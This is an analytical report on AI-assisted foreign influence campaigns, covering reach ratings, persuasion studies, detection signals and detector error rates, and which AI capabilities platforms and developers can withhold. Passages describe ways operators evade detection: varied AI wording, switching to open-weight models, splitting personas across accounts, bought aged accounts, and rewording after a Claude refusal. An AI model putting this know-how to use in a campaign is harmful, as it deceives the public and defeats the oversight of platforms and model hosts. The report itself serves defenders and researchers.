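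| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 accounts | Two | Its own accounts and fake news outlet |
| MEK-linked operation | Not reported | Two | The movement's own media and amplifier accounts |
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| Russian state-media desks | Four Claude accounts | Not rated | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT |

The operation with the most articles in the table and the one with the most accounts were both rated Category Two. Eight ratings can't establish a correlation between size and rating, particularly when some sizes are counted in articles and others in accounts, but volume clearly wasn't enough to earn either operation a higher rating.

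Two of the Category Three ratings may also be one category too high. By Nimmo's definition, an operation that runs on several platforms but spreads on none of them belongs in Category Two. Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi videos reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them, and it based the UAE-linked rating on activity across several platforms. The ratings could still be right if outsiders ran some of those channels.

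The Central African operation reached people because it had a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. According to investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, set up and funded the station in 2017. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui used Claude to turn talking points into scripts for it. The operation also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists in return for airtime. The material would have sounded like ordinary local programming to listeners.

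The Russian state-media desks already had an even larger audience. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write Russian-language articles, some with false claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. A chain of outlets then repeated the stories, so each outlet seemed to confirm the others.

State media gave Anthropic's cases their widest authentic reach, but the outlets already had those audiences, and AI let one employee do the work of several. A broadcaster's total audience is also not the audience for what Claude wrote. The individual pieces that Anthropic matched to published ones ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that was broadcast, and Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' work had passed through a model.

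### Forged letters and planted articles

A month later, OpenAI reported the widest spread it had yet seen from an operation it had disrupted. Its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), covers a Russian campaign in Latin America, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, which it named "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators ran a front called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research group on India's relations with Latin America. Using a fake persona named Mia Clark, they hired local researchers and paid their salaries. These employees did real research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The center published more than 60 articles, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026).

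Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these falsehoods spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them.

One hoax in Peru needed little more than an email address. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. They said some schools did so and sent back photographs. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

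OpenAI placed the campaign in Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their internal reports are poor evidence of what they achieved. The press stories are better evidence because OpenAI could find them itself.

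AI explains little of this success. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign content. The Internet Research Agency could already send email, hire staff and forge letters.

The Iranian campaign allows a closer comparison because the same operators used the same model for two methods of distribution. They used seven invented bylines to offer small and medium-sized online outlets articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two.

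The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, or about six a month. A single freelance journalist could write that many by hand. LKM's sites published nearly ninety times as many articles and never rose above Category Two. The model gave the Iranian operators fluent English and a plausible pitch to an editor. Darren Linvill told NPR that AI had helped them produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. In this case, the quality of the writing improved distribution, rather than the volume.

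A Category Four rating still gives little indication of how many people read the articles. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but only a fraction of them would have seen any given piece. Another was the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication.

OpenAI reviewed the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years and found that those that got into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This may be partly because of the scale used to rate them, which puts an operation in Category Four once mainstream media carry its content, however few people read it. But the difference isn't only in the scoring, since some operations drew official denials while others posted comments that nobody answered.

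An impressive front does not guarantee a large audience either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the sham research institute with the index of national sovereignty. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's site, 34 were copied from elsewhere. The institute's social media posts typically got few views, although related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three and thought its infrastructure mattered more than its audience.

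### What exposure did in 2016

People who see propaganda may ignore it or already agree with it. The best field evidence on whether seeing it changes people's views predates language models. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed the same 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election and reconstructed which posts from Russian accounts could have appeared in each person's feed. This let them compare how views changed among people with heavy, light and no exposure.

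One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from the Russian accounts, and people who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, an average user could have seen about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's political attitudes, polarisation or voting. One likely reason is that the posts mostly reached committed Republicans, who had little room to move further towards Donald Trump.

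Multiplying such a campaign by ten would raise average exposure from four posts a day to forty, still well below exposure to the news media. If the accounts kept the same followers, 70% of the extra posts would go to the same one percent of users. More output would change this only if it reached different readers, which could happen if an agent chose whom to address or if accounts replied under popular posts.

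The study can't rule out small effects. A simple percentage from a sample of about 1,500 has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, and a much smaller shift can decide a close election. The study also covered only Twitter, so it missed the agency's activity on Facebook and Instagram, and it didn't measure the effects of the stolen Democratic emails or of news coverage about the trolls. Its findings may not apply to models that hold conversations with people, because the accounts it studied broadcast to followers.

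Wack and colleagues tested persuasion more directly. They had 880 American adults read DC Weekly articles from before and after the site adopted AI, and found that the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is a real gain for a propagandist because the site had also doubled its output. But the researchers gave participants the articles to read, so the experiment doesn't show how many readers the site found.

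Conversations in laboratory studies have shifted participants' opinions by several points, but those participants had agreed to take part. No field study has yet followed people exposed to an automated campaign and measured whether their opinions or votes changed.

### What defenders take away

Defenders are probably weaker in some ways and stronger in others than when the Internet Research Agency was active. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the US government was pulling back from efforts to debunk influence campaigns and warn the public about them. But AI companies now help with defence, since they can see a campaign while its operators are still writing it, and they share what they learn. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, and the Central African one after a tip from outside investigators.

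Removal works best against mass posting from fake accounts, the kind of distribution that automation makes easiest. A platform can delete a thousand fake accounts and everything they posted. If a real newspaper has printed a story, the platform has no fake account to delete, and a correction may reach fewer people than the story did. The Iranian bylines remained in use for more than a year. Defenders may therefore cancel much of the gain from mass posting while doing little about a few well-placed forgeries.

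In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, Renée DiResta (2026) argues that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. She starts from Anthropic's Iranian and Russian cases, which fit that judgement well. AI demonstrably helped with planning and writing in those cases, but nobody measured a change in opinion.

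The four-premise argument is therefore well supported at the start and doubtful in the middle. It also assumes that a campaign works by showing a message to many people and convincing some of them, but campaigns can have an effect in other ways.

### The appearance of agreement

A campaign may influence people by making a view look popular. A resident who has never thought about the swimming pool may read thirty complaints about it, conclude that everyone is angry, and keep quiet about liking the mayoral candidate, even if none of the complaints convinces her that the pool is badly run. Volume would matter a great deal here, because one persona can't look like a crowd. Linvill and Warren had the same effect in mind when they compared the replies on X to yard signs.

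Operators do try to reach and persuade more people by producing more content. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an operation called Sneer Review that wrote both posts and the replies to them. It generated critical comments about a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, then produced a long article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash, at least some of which the operation had created itself. OpenAI did not show that anyone believed the article's claim.

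There is good evidence from outside politics that false signs of approval can lead other people to approve too. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some new comments on a social news site a single false up-vote. The next person to see one of these comments was 32% more likely to vote it up, and its final score was 25% higher on average. False down-votes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

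The experiment shows that one fake vote can change how real people vote in public. It did not measure whether those people changed their private opinions, and they had no reason to suspect a campaign. A reader who notices fifty new accounts posting the same complaint may discount all of them. Fake comments also can't make a view look popular if hardly anyone sees them, as in most of the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described.

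A campaign can also try to change what people discuss rather than what they believe. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, introduce a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Linvill, Warren and others at Clemson University. The researchers followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 through social media and into Google searches. Searches are a better measure of interest than likes, because people have to choose to look a story up. They don't show belief, because people also search for things they doubt. Whether people believe the stories may not matter if the campaign's aim is to get voters to spend a week discussing corruption in Kyiv.

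### Long private conversations

Eady and colleagues studied posts, and conversations may work differently. In a conversation, an AI model can answer a person's own objections and keep talking with them for weeks. If the laboratory results carried over to private messages, a campaign that held 10,000 real conversations could matter more than one that published a million posts.

The documented cases show that operators can start such conversations. The MEK-linked agent talked politics with a real activist's contacts, and a China-based intelligence operator used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters there. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. This was espionage rather than an effort to shape public opinion, but Claude removed a language barrier that a foreign propagandist would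 also face in private messages.

Anthropic did not report in either case whether the conversations changed anyone's mind. The eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues is a reason for caution, since many of its users never raised the chosen subject. Strangers sending private messages also have to persuade people to answer, while laboratory participants answer because they are part of a study. For now, the support for this reply comes mostly from experiments and from operators' belief that the method is worth trying.

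### Small audiences, and machines

Some operations target a few specific people. The UAE-linked operator profiled 18 members of the European Parliament, compiled files on United Nations experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. It also created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The number of people who saw the 300 social media accounts would hardly matter if such testimony influenced one resolution.

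There is good evidence that one operation reported by Anthropic tried to get ghost-written testimony into a UN Human Rights Council session, but poor evidence that it succeeded. Anthropic's summary of trends describes the testimony as "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but its account of the case says the company could not confirm that any testimony or file had reached its intended audience.

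Harassment doesn't need to persuade the public either, because its audience is the target. In the Central African Republic, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources. The original plan could have put someone in danger by convincing a single officer. In another case, an operator linked to China planned to file mass complaints about Uyghur diaspora journalists and to amplify attacks on them with bots. Anthropic reported the plan but no outcome. Automation could plausibly increase the harm here in proportion to the output, since one person has to read, or at least endure, everything the accounts send.

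Operators can also target AI assistants that search the web to answer people's questions. On a subject that reputable outlets haven't covered, an assistant may find only sites that a propagandist has built. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested this with 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. It found that 70% of Claude's answers and 71% of Mistral's repeated contested or false claims from sites directed by the Kremlin or aligned with it.

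Those percentages do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, where the models had few other sources. The models would probably do better on questions about well-reported events. But the finding does show that easily produced text can succeed on poorly covered subjects even if no people read it at first, since an operation can become the only source on a subject by publishing pages, without needing followers.

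The risk appeared outside a test during the 2026 midterm elections. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The article argues that a chatbot can lend a claim more credibility than any social media post. That is plausible, but judging the damage would require knowing how many voters asked about Talarico or believed the answer.

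Some operators already seem to be writing for machines. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which posed as an American think tank but was set up by a marketing firm that works for the Israeli government. In little more than a week, the institute published over 100 reports with no named authors, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. A search engine can index all of these reports, even though few people would read that many in a week. The case shows intent and speed, but not whether any assistant adopted the institute's claims.

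### The campaigns nobody has caught

All the ratings so far describe detected operations. If clumsy campaigns are easier to catch, the known cases will make AI look less effective than it is. Suppose half of all campaigns are clumsy and half are skilled, and investigators catch 80% of the clumsy ones but only 20% of the skilled ones. Four in five known cases would then be clumsy, compared with half of all campaigns.

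There is some reason to expect this bias because Anthropic and OpenAI mostly describe people who used their hosted models, often from countries where the companies don't offer access. A careful operator could run an open-weight model instead. Early detection has a related effect. LKM's network received a low rating partly because Anthropic stepped in early.

Selection can also make campaigns look more successful than they usually are. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, so its report probably leaves out many unremarkable failures. Campaigns that reach newspapers or provoke official denials also attract investigators, which should make the most successful ones easier to find. Nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the opposite bias.

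Dark Clark shows that detecting a successful campaign can depend on luck. OpenAI learned about it largely because the operators asked ChatGPT to write up their work for their superiors. If they had written those reports themselves, the company might have missed the only Category Five operation it has ever disrupted. Dark Clark is therefore evidence that the known cases understate what influence operations achieve. It is much weaker evidence that they understate what automation adds, because the campaign owed most of its reach to forged documents and real newspapers.

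## How automated campaigns are detected

Each defender sees a different part of a campaign. OpenAI found Dark Clark because it could read what the operators typed into ChatGPT. A newspaper editor who received one of the forged letters could not see those prompts, and OpenAI could not see how readers reacted to the story.

### What each defender can see

A company that hosts a model sees a campaign while the operators are building it, including their standing instructions, drafts and code, and anything they reveal about themselves. The staff of three Iranian state propaganda bodies, for example, hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude. Once the text leaves the model, the company has to search the public web for matching posts, and it can't verify the view counts on an operator's own dashboard. If the operator runs an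 open-weight model, the developer sees none of this activity.

A social media company sees when each account was created, where it connects from, what it does and who responds. The company doesn't see any prompts behind the posts, so it may be unable to tell whether a person, a script or an agent decided to post. It also sees activity only on its own platform, and most of the networks in Meta's August 2026 report had accounts or websites elsewhere.

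Outside researchers mostly see public posts, and they can collect fewer than they once could. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) uses examples of human writing that academics collected before X began charging for its research interface. Telegram publishes no data on the accounts it removes, according to *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026). Researchers therefore rarely know for certain which accounts belong to a campaign. They often train and test their detectors on accounts that platforms have already removed, which favours the kinds of campaign that platforms can already find.

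Companies can combine these views by sharing information. Meta found the accounts promoting the sham Russian research institute after reviewing information from OpenAI. OpenAI had seen the operators producing the material, and Meta could see which Facebook and Instagram accounts were spreading it.

### Five kinds of signal

| Signal | What investigators look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The same wording, images or claims on many accounts | Bad Grammar's accounts posting a model's refusal messages |
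| Timing | Accounts that act together, or at hours that don't fit their supposed lives | The French agency's sites publishing near-identical articles within minutes |
| Shared infrastructure | Websites or accounts that depend on the same servers or software | One installation serving about 70 news sites |
| Account history | Creation dates, past names and sudden changes in behaviour | Hungarian Pages that all changed their names just before a campaign |
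| Network structure | Who follows, shares and comments on whom | Clusters of Israeli-run accounts that existed to comment on a few main ones |

Varied AI text weakens checks for repeated wording, but it does not change when an account was created, which server hosts a website or whose posts an account shares. One network that Meta traced to Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for its news sites. But some of its accounts posted identical messages in quick succession, which suggested to Meta that a script was running the accounts.

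Behaviour can be the better evidence even when people write the posts. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, studied 12,064 Reddit users active between 2015 and 2018, including 99 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency. They trained some detectors only on what each user did, such as starting a thread or replying to one, and another on what the user wrote. They scored the detectors with a measure called F1:

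F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation, and recall is the share of the operation's accounts that the detector flags. Averaged over the agency's accounts and ordinary users, the best detector based on actions scored 94.9% and the one based on text scored 91.2%. The gap was much wider when accounts had taken only three actions, with scores of 91.4% and 74.2%, so a platform that watched behaviour could have caught many of these accounts before they built a following.

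All 99 accounts came from one organisation, and people ran them before modern language models existed. Eighteen of them behaved much more like ordinary users than the rest.

*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* compares detecting bots by their account records with detecting them by their text, using 2,432 older Twitter accounts. It scores detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bot as more suspicious than a randomly chosen person, so guessing earns 0.5. A detector that used account age, follower counts and similar facts scored 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used text. Editing the bots' posts to look more like people's made only the text detector worse. The test was probably easier than real detection, though, because 46% of the people in the sample and almost none of the bots had verified accounts, and bots are easier to tell from celebrities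 than from ordinary people with few followers.

### Meta's assessment and the swarm forecast

Meta said in an August 2026 report that every covert network it described had used generative AI, for tasks ranging from creating profile photos to automating the production of text and video. It still judged, as it had a year earlier, that behavioural and technical defences were holding up against such networks. It said it had found the networks through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts, which are "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI".

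This is Meta's judgement of its own defences, based on the networks it caught. It is good evidence that using AI does not make a network invisible, but it can't show what share of networks Meta misses. The case that began with information from OpenAI suggests that Meta's own signals aren't always the first to detect a network.

Schroeder and colleagues are more pessimistic. They point out that detectors of coordinated accounts generally look for activity too similar to have arisen independently. Agents that vary as much as real people do would be harder for these detectors to catch. The warning covers posting rhythms as well as wording, so it applies to some of the behavioural signals Meta relies on.

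The two positions differ mainly on how long behavioural detection will keep working. Schroeder and colleagues still want platforms to watch continuously for improbable coordination, rather than judge whether posts are true, and they call the signs of it "imperfect fingerprints". Meta calls the defenders' advantage real but "likely not indefinite".

In one experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then added small groups of artificial channels, in which a language model wrote ordinary-looking posts and also promoted an invented story. Because they had planted the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels a detector should find.

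Three simple detectors looked for identical text, shared links and synchronised posting, respectively. Each worked well on campaigns that left the trace it looked for and failed on the others. The most successful detector compared the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian. It detected every campaign that promoted its story often, regardless of how the model worded it. It did much worse on campaigns that promoted their story less often, where at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

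Varying the wording with AI defeated the check for identical text, but a campaign still has to repeat its message, and software can sometimes recognise that message in new words. The detectors used only public posts. Meta can combine such comparisons with technical data that outsiders don't have, so the experiment is better evidence of what researchers can detect than of what platforms can.

Schroeder and colleagues also recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis moved their campaigns into a simulated Telegram, where a language model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts, every detector failed. The simulated channels scored about 40 times as high for similarity as the real ones, so the whole platform looked like one large campaign. Simulations need more varied ordinary channels before researchers can learn much from them about detectors that compare meaning.

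### Tests on text and accounts from language models

In tests, some detectors identify accounts run by language models very accurately. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines profile information, activity patterns and estimates of whether software wrote each post. It correctly classified 98.46% of test accounts from Fox8-23, a public dataset of 1,140 real Twitter bots that posted machine-written text and 1,140 people. On BotSim-24, a public dataset of 1,906 bots from a simulation and 1,000 people, it was right about 97.50% of test accounts, while several older detectors did no better than guessing.

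The text of the posts contributed surprisingly little. With profile information alone, the detector scored as well on Fox8-23 as it did with all its inputs, and it reached 99% on BotSim-24. This fits the other evidence in favour of account history. However, the human accounts in Fox8-23 came from older research collections than the bots did, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the collections apart.

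Wang and colleagues also split the accounts in each dataset at random into training and test sets, so the detector was tested on bots from the same source as those it was trained on. A platform facing a new operator, or an operator with a new model, has no such examples to train on.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, tested how well detectors work on unfamiliar operators, using 20 campaigns that Twitter had removed and archived. Detectors trained and tested on the same state's campaigns had an average F1 of 0.84 to 0.92, but this fell to 0.52 to 0.55 on another state's campaigns. Nobody in the archive was adapting to these detectors, so most of the loss came from the change of operator. The researchers then had simulated accounts and detectors train against one another, and trained a new detector on the resulting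 accounts, from the easiest to catch to the hardest. On operators it had never seen, the new detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.62 for a detector trained only on the archive. However, the simulated accounts may not adapt as a real operator would.

Detectors that judge a single post also struggle with text from unfamiliar models. Dawkins and colleagues generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. Detectors trained on text from the same standard model that wrote the posts identified up to 99% of them correctly. Accuracy fell sharply when the posts came from models that had extra training on real tweets and that the detector could not access. Training the detector on a closely related model did not solve the problem. Real defenders will usually lack access too, because an operator has no reason to publish a custom model.

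Reading carefully doesn't help much either. In the same study, people trying to tell human tweets from a specially trained model's were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

### A thousand accounts among a million

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are automated, and a detector catches 95% of the automated ones while wrongly flagging 1% of real users:

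correct flags = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

false flags = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged accounts are automated, or about one in twelve. If the platform suspended every flagged account, it would silence more than ten real people for each bot. Investigators would need more than 900 hours to review the flags at five minutes each.

The same detector would look very accurate in a typical experiment. With 1,000 bots and 1,000 people, it would correctly flag 950 bots and wrongly flag 10 people, so 99% of its flags would be right. The result differs only because real users no longer outnumber the bots by 999 to 1.

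An error rate of 1% is fairly demanding by current standards. The published scores for TRACE-Bot imply that it wrongly flagged 4 of 228 people in one test and 9 of 200 in the other. At those rates, it would flag about 17,500 or 45,000 real users in the example. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) argue in *NormDetect* that detectors of machine-written text must make very few such mistakes, because each one affects a human writer. They designed their detector to keep the rate of false flags at or below 1%.

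Platforms can do better than that across all posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the share of Facebook and Instagram content that the company removed by mistake at less than 0.1%. The figure counts posts rather than accounts, and it covers every kind of rule. At that rate, Meta could still wrongly remove as many as 100 million of every 100 billion posts. In the example, a detector that flagged 0.1% of real users would produce 999 false flags, slightly more than its 950 correct ones.

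Combining signals helps much more. Suppose investigators check all 10,940 flagged accounts for a second, unrelated signal with the same 95% and 1% rates. About 900 automated accounts and 100 real users would remain, so nine flags in ten would be right. This is a good reason to look for networks instead of judging accounts one at a time. The gain would be smaller in practice because signals overlap. A resident who posts about the swimming pool all day and always shares the same campaigner's posts could trigger both signals.

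Detectors can also wrongly flag one political side more than another. To find 80% of the channels in their hardest quiet campaign, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to let the meaning-based detector wrongly flag 16.6% of ordinary channels, or about 30 ordinary channels for eight in the campaign. It flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A detector that compared words instead of meaning flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the war with Iran. Some groups were small (only eight channels were Israeli), so the exact percentages are unreliable. This probably happens because some outlets relay the same news agencies or repeat one another, which looks much like coordination.

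Platforms can also use reports from users. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots that had learned by trial and error to spread messages and avoid suspension. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part and reported suspicious accounts each day. Individual participants were poor at identifying bots, with an average F1 of about 0.45. Native English speakers scored 0.516 and other participants 0.153, perhaps because the bots were discussing American politics. Combining participants' reports with AI detectors' predictions worked better than using either alone.

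Those participants had an easier task than real users would. The organisers asked them to look for bots and offered a bonus for finding them, and more than a quarter of the accounts on the network were bots. If only one account in a thousand were a bot, most of the accounts that equally suspicious users reported would belong to real people.

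## Which permissions matter most, and who can withhold them

Detection begins once a campaign has left traces, but companies and governments can also act earlier by withholding something the campaign needs. With everything connected, the invented 100-hour campaign needs 12.9 hours of work a week and runs about 7.8 times as fast as it would by hand. Removing one capability at a time shows how much withholding each would slow the campaign.

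### The campaign with one part missing

Without text generation, people have to write the posts themselves, which takes the original 40 hours and raises the total to 52.5 hours. The campaign then runs only about 1.9 times as fast as it did by hand. If people took back account upkeep instead, it would run about 2.4 times as fast, and if they took back monitoring and replies, about 3.1 times as fast.

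Other capabilities do only part of these jobs. Suppose the campaign publishes 700 posts a week. Without publishing tools, somebody has to paste them in. At two minutes each, that takes about 23 of the 30 hours of account upkeep and cuts the gain to about 2.9. Without memory, the operator has to look up what each persona has already said. If the personas answer fifty people a day and each search takes a minute, the searches add nearly six hours a week and leave a gain of 5.3.

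If the AI cannot act unsupervised, a person must approve every post. At ten seconds each, 700 posts take about two hours, and the campaign still runs 6.7 times as fast. If the reviewer reads at the middle of Musser's range and discards a quarter of the drafts, the review takes nearly nine hours and the campaign runs 4.7 times as fast.

Audience data affects what the campaign achieves more than how long the work takes. If the British results on tailoring carried over, losing personal profiles would reduce the effect of each conversation by about 5%. Losing the feed of public posts and replies would hurt the campaign more, because a person would have to monitor them, and the gain could fall to 3.1.

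Accounts don't fit the comparison. No amount of work will publish a post without one, so removing them all ends the campaign.

The ranking depends on how the invented hours are divided among tasks. If account upkeep took 50 hours and writing took 20, doing the upkeep by hand would reduce the gain to 1.6, while writing by hand would reduce it to 3.0.

### What an operator can replace

An operator who loses a capability will look for a substitute before going back to manual work, and AI text generation has good substitutes. If a developer closes the operator's account, the operator can switch to an open-weight model. Even if that model made writing only 20 times faster, rather than 100, the campaign would still run 6.9 times as fast. The operator could also hire writers, and at Musser's average of 44 cents a post, 700 posts a week would cost about $300. Dark Clark hardly needed a model for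 its publications because, Antoniuk reports, its unwitting employees appear to have produced much of the material.

New accounts are nearly as easy to replace, requiring only a phone verification, but credible ones are much harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a case study of an operation called "Vague Focus", describes only one account with a substantial following, about 17,000 people on X. Its first owner created it in 2014 under another name and posted for three days, then it was silent until mid-2024. OpenAI considered this typical of accounts that an operator has taken over, and warned against relying heavily on the follower count.

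A likely Russian operation that OpenAI calls "No Bell" had a Facebook Page named Kenya Watchtower. The Page was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators got it from an unrelated supplier. The operation's most popular Page had only about 3,000 followers. The operation did better with African news websites, which published articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. Those articles put the operation at the low end of Category Four. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's research database. An editor who had made the same search could have rejected his articles and kept the operation from reaching the site's readers.

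Controls on text generation affect the largest share of an influence operation's work, but they are the easiest to get around. Controls on credible accounts are harder to get around because replacing those accounts is slow or risky.

| Capability | Work it removes, and the gain left without it | Substitutes | Who can withhold it | Evidence that it helps a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | Writing and translating (1.9) | Open-weight models, hired writers | Developers of hosted models | Strong for output, weak for reach |
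| Persistent memory | Looking up what a persona has said (5.3) | An ordinary database | Hosts of products with built-in memory | Good for shared instructions, weak for personas that last months |
| Publishing tools | Pasting and scheduling (2.9) | Browser agents, cheap labour | Platforms | Good for output |
| Credible accounts | Waiting and winning followers (no posts without any account) | Stolen or bought accounts, real news outlets | Platforms, account owners, editors | Strong for reach, unmeasured for opinion |
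| Audience data | Finding people to address (as low as 3.1) | Public posts, advertising systems | Platforms and holders of private records | Fair for choosing whom to address, weak for tailoring |
| Unsupervised action | Reading drafts (4.7 to 6.7) | More staff, fixed scripts | Hosts of agents | Weak, mostly simulations and unnamed officials |

### Reading, posting and controlling many accounts

Companies can also grant part of a capability. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for a connected account. ChatGPT can ask before doing anything, read freely but ask before making changes, carry out low-risk actions without asking, or carry out every supported action. The general menu does not offer the last option, though a user may be able to choose it for a particular account. Sending a message or comment may need extra review.

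For the mayoral campaign, permission to post matters more than permission to read, because with a read-only agent the operator still spends over three hours a day pasting. But reading can do harm without any posting. Anthropic banned an account that appeared to belong to a commercial surveillance company and was sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The customer gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. The MEK-linked operators collected material from more than 500 channels and grouped people inside Iran by details including arrest history. Being on such a list could put a person in more danger than any propaganda post would.

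The number of social media accounts an agent controls also matters, because fifty invented personas can make a minority opinion look like the opinion of a whole town, while a single persona is only a nuisance. A company that hosts agents could limit how many of these accounts each customer connects. The limit would also burden honest businesses, such as a marketing firm that runs accounts for dozens of clients with their consent. An operator could get around it by dividing the personas among several customer accounts, much as the Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts.

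Tech Edition's *Meta outlines evolving scam and influence threats in latest adversarial report* mentions Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data, and changing things or communicating outside. The rule guards against strangers who hijack an agent through hidden instructions. It would not stop the nurse, whose agent needs only to read public posts and publish replies.

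### Approval before posting

Users of Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, choose what the agent can do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. When a dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help using read-only tools, according to Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026). One tester's dot found that he had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he agreed. In a similar example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent finds a lower price for a television and starts a refund request after the owner approves.

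According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the user when necessary.

The Grok Bot, an agent from the AI company xAI, usually acts without asking. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* describes an automated reviewer that checks each action and holds only some for the user's approval. A user can press "Always allow" to let similar actions through, or turn the reviewer off. Work that the user did not directly request gets stricter treatment. An email from a scheduled routine, for instance, stays a draft until the user presses Send. xAI also advises users to require approval before the agent publishes, but users can ignore this advice.

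All these systems prompt the account holder for permission, which protects a resident whose agent is about to post something foolish but does little to stop a propagandist. The MEK-linked operation had its own approval committee, so a software prompt would only have added another approval step.

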